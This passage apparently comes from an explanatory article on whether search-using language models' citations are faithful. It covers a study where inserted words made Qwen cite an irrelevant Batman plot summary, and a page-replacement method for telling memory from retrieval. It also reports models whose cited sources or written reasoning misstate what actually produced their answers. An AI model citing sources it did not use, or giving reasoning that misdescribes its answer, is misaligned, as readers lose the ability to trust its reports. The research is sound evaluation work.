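The comparison matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without the added words, Qwen2.5-7B cited these documents 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen them for being cited. With the words, it cited them 79–90% of the time. That rate looks alarming without the baseline, so Wallat and colleagues' 55% is hard to interpret.

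For relevant documents that Qwen hadn't cited, the comparison rate is zero, so the whole effect comes from the added words. The effect was 9–15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

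Training a model to search didn't measurably help. Search-R1 and ReSearch, both trained from the same Qwen model, had about the same rates as that model, and a third agent did slightly worse. The test could only detect changes of about seven points or more, so smaller improvements are possible. All the models were given fixed passages instead of searching for themselves.

Khan and Bhuyan's test shows that a few matching words can lead Qwen to cite a page. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the test doesn't quite show this, because Qwen may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. Qwen can also answer from memory and still cite the same page in both runs. To find out whether the model used a page, researchers have to change the fact on the page itself.

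### Replacing a page

In the tram line example, suppose a newer model's training data include the postponement, so it has the correct date, 14 June, in its memory. A user asks when the line opens, and the model searches, finds the news item, answers "14 June" and cites the item. The answer is right and the source supports it, but the trace can't prove whether the model took the date from the item or from memory.

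A researcher first asks the question several times without search to confirm that the model answers 14 June from memory. They then run the search again, but replace the news item with a copy that gives the date as 9 September. They also make sure that no other search result contains either date. The possible outcomes are:

| The model's answer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 9 September, citing the item | The page determined the date, and the citation is faithful |
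| 14 June, citing the item | The date came from memory, and the citation is unfaithful and no longer supports the claim |
| 14 June, noting that the item disagrees | The model preferred its memory, but the reader can see the conflict |
| Both dates, or no answer | The page affected the answer without replacing the model's memory |

Researchers have to alter the item before the model writes anything about it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), which tests models that use tools to examine images, explains that replaying a model's earlier thoughts can carry over information from the original result. In this example, an old thought such as "the item says 14 June" would give the model the date that the researcher had just removed.

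Deleting the page could suggest that it made no difference, because the model would still answer 14 June from memory. If the page were altered instead, the same model might answer 9 September. Both results are possible because either the page or the model's memory was enough to produce the original answer. Altering the page shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, but it doesn't prove which one the model relied on when they agreed.

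The outcome with the faithful citation also contains a factual error, because the line doesn't open on 9 September. A model that always follows the page will be easy to trace, but it will repeat every mistake on the page. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) present a method that makes models follow documents more closely, and they warn that it will also make models follow documents that are wrong.

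Their tests show roughly how often each outcome occurs. They edited passages to contradict what the models had learned, and with ordinary retrieval, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the edited answer 58–78% of the time. The remaining answers didn't all come from memory, because the scoring required an exact match. An edited page can also confuse a model. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that replacing familiar names in a document with invented ones made models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, worse at reasoning about it. An answer such as 3 July would match neither the page nor the model's memory and would reveal little about either.

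The researcher should also compare the trace with the log. If the model writes that the item confirms 14 June, the log shows this is false. If the model notes the new date and then answers 14 June anyway, the thought is accurate but doesn't explain the answer. The second pattern seems common. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites a test by Wallat and colleagues in which models saw statements that contradicted what they had learned about recently changed facts. The models often reasoned that the fact might have changed, but their final answers rarely reflected this reasoning.
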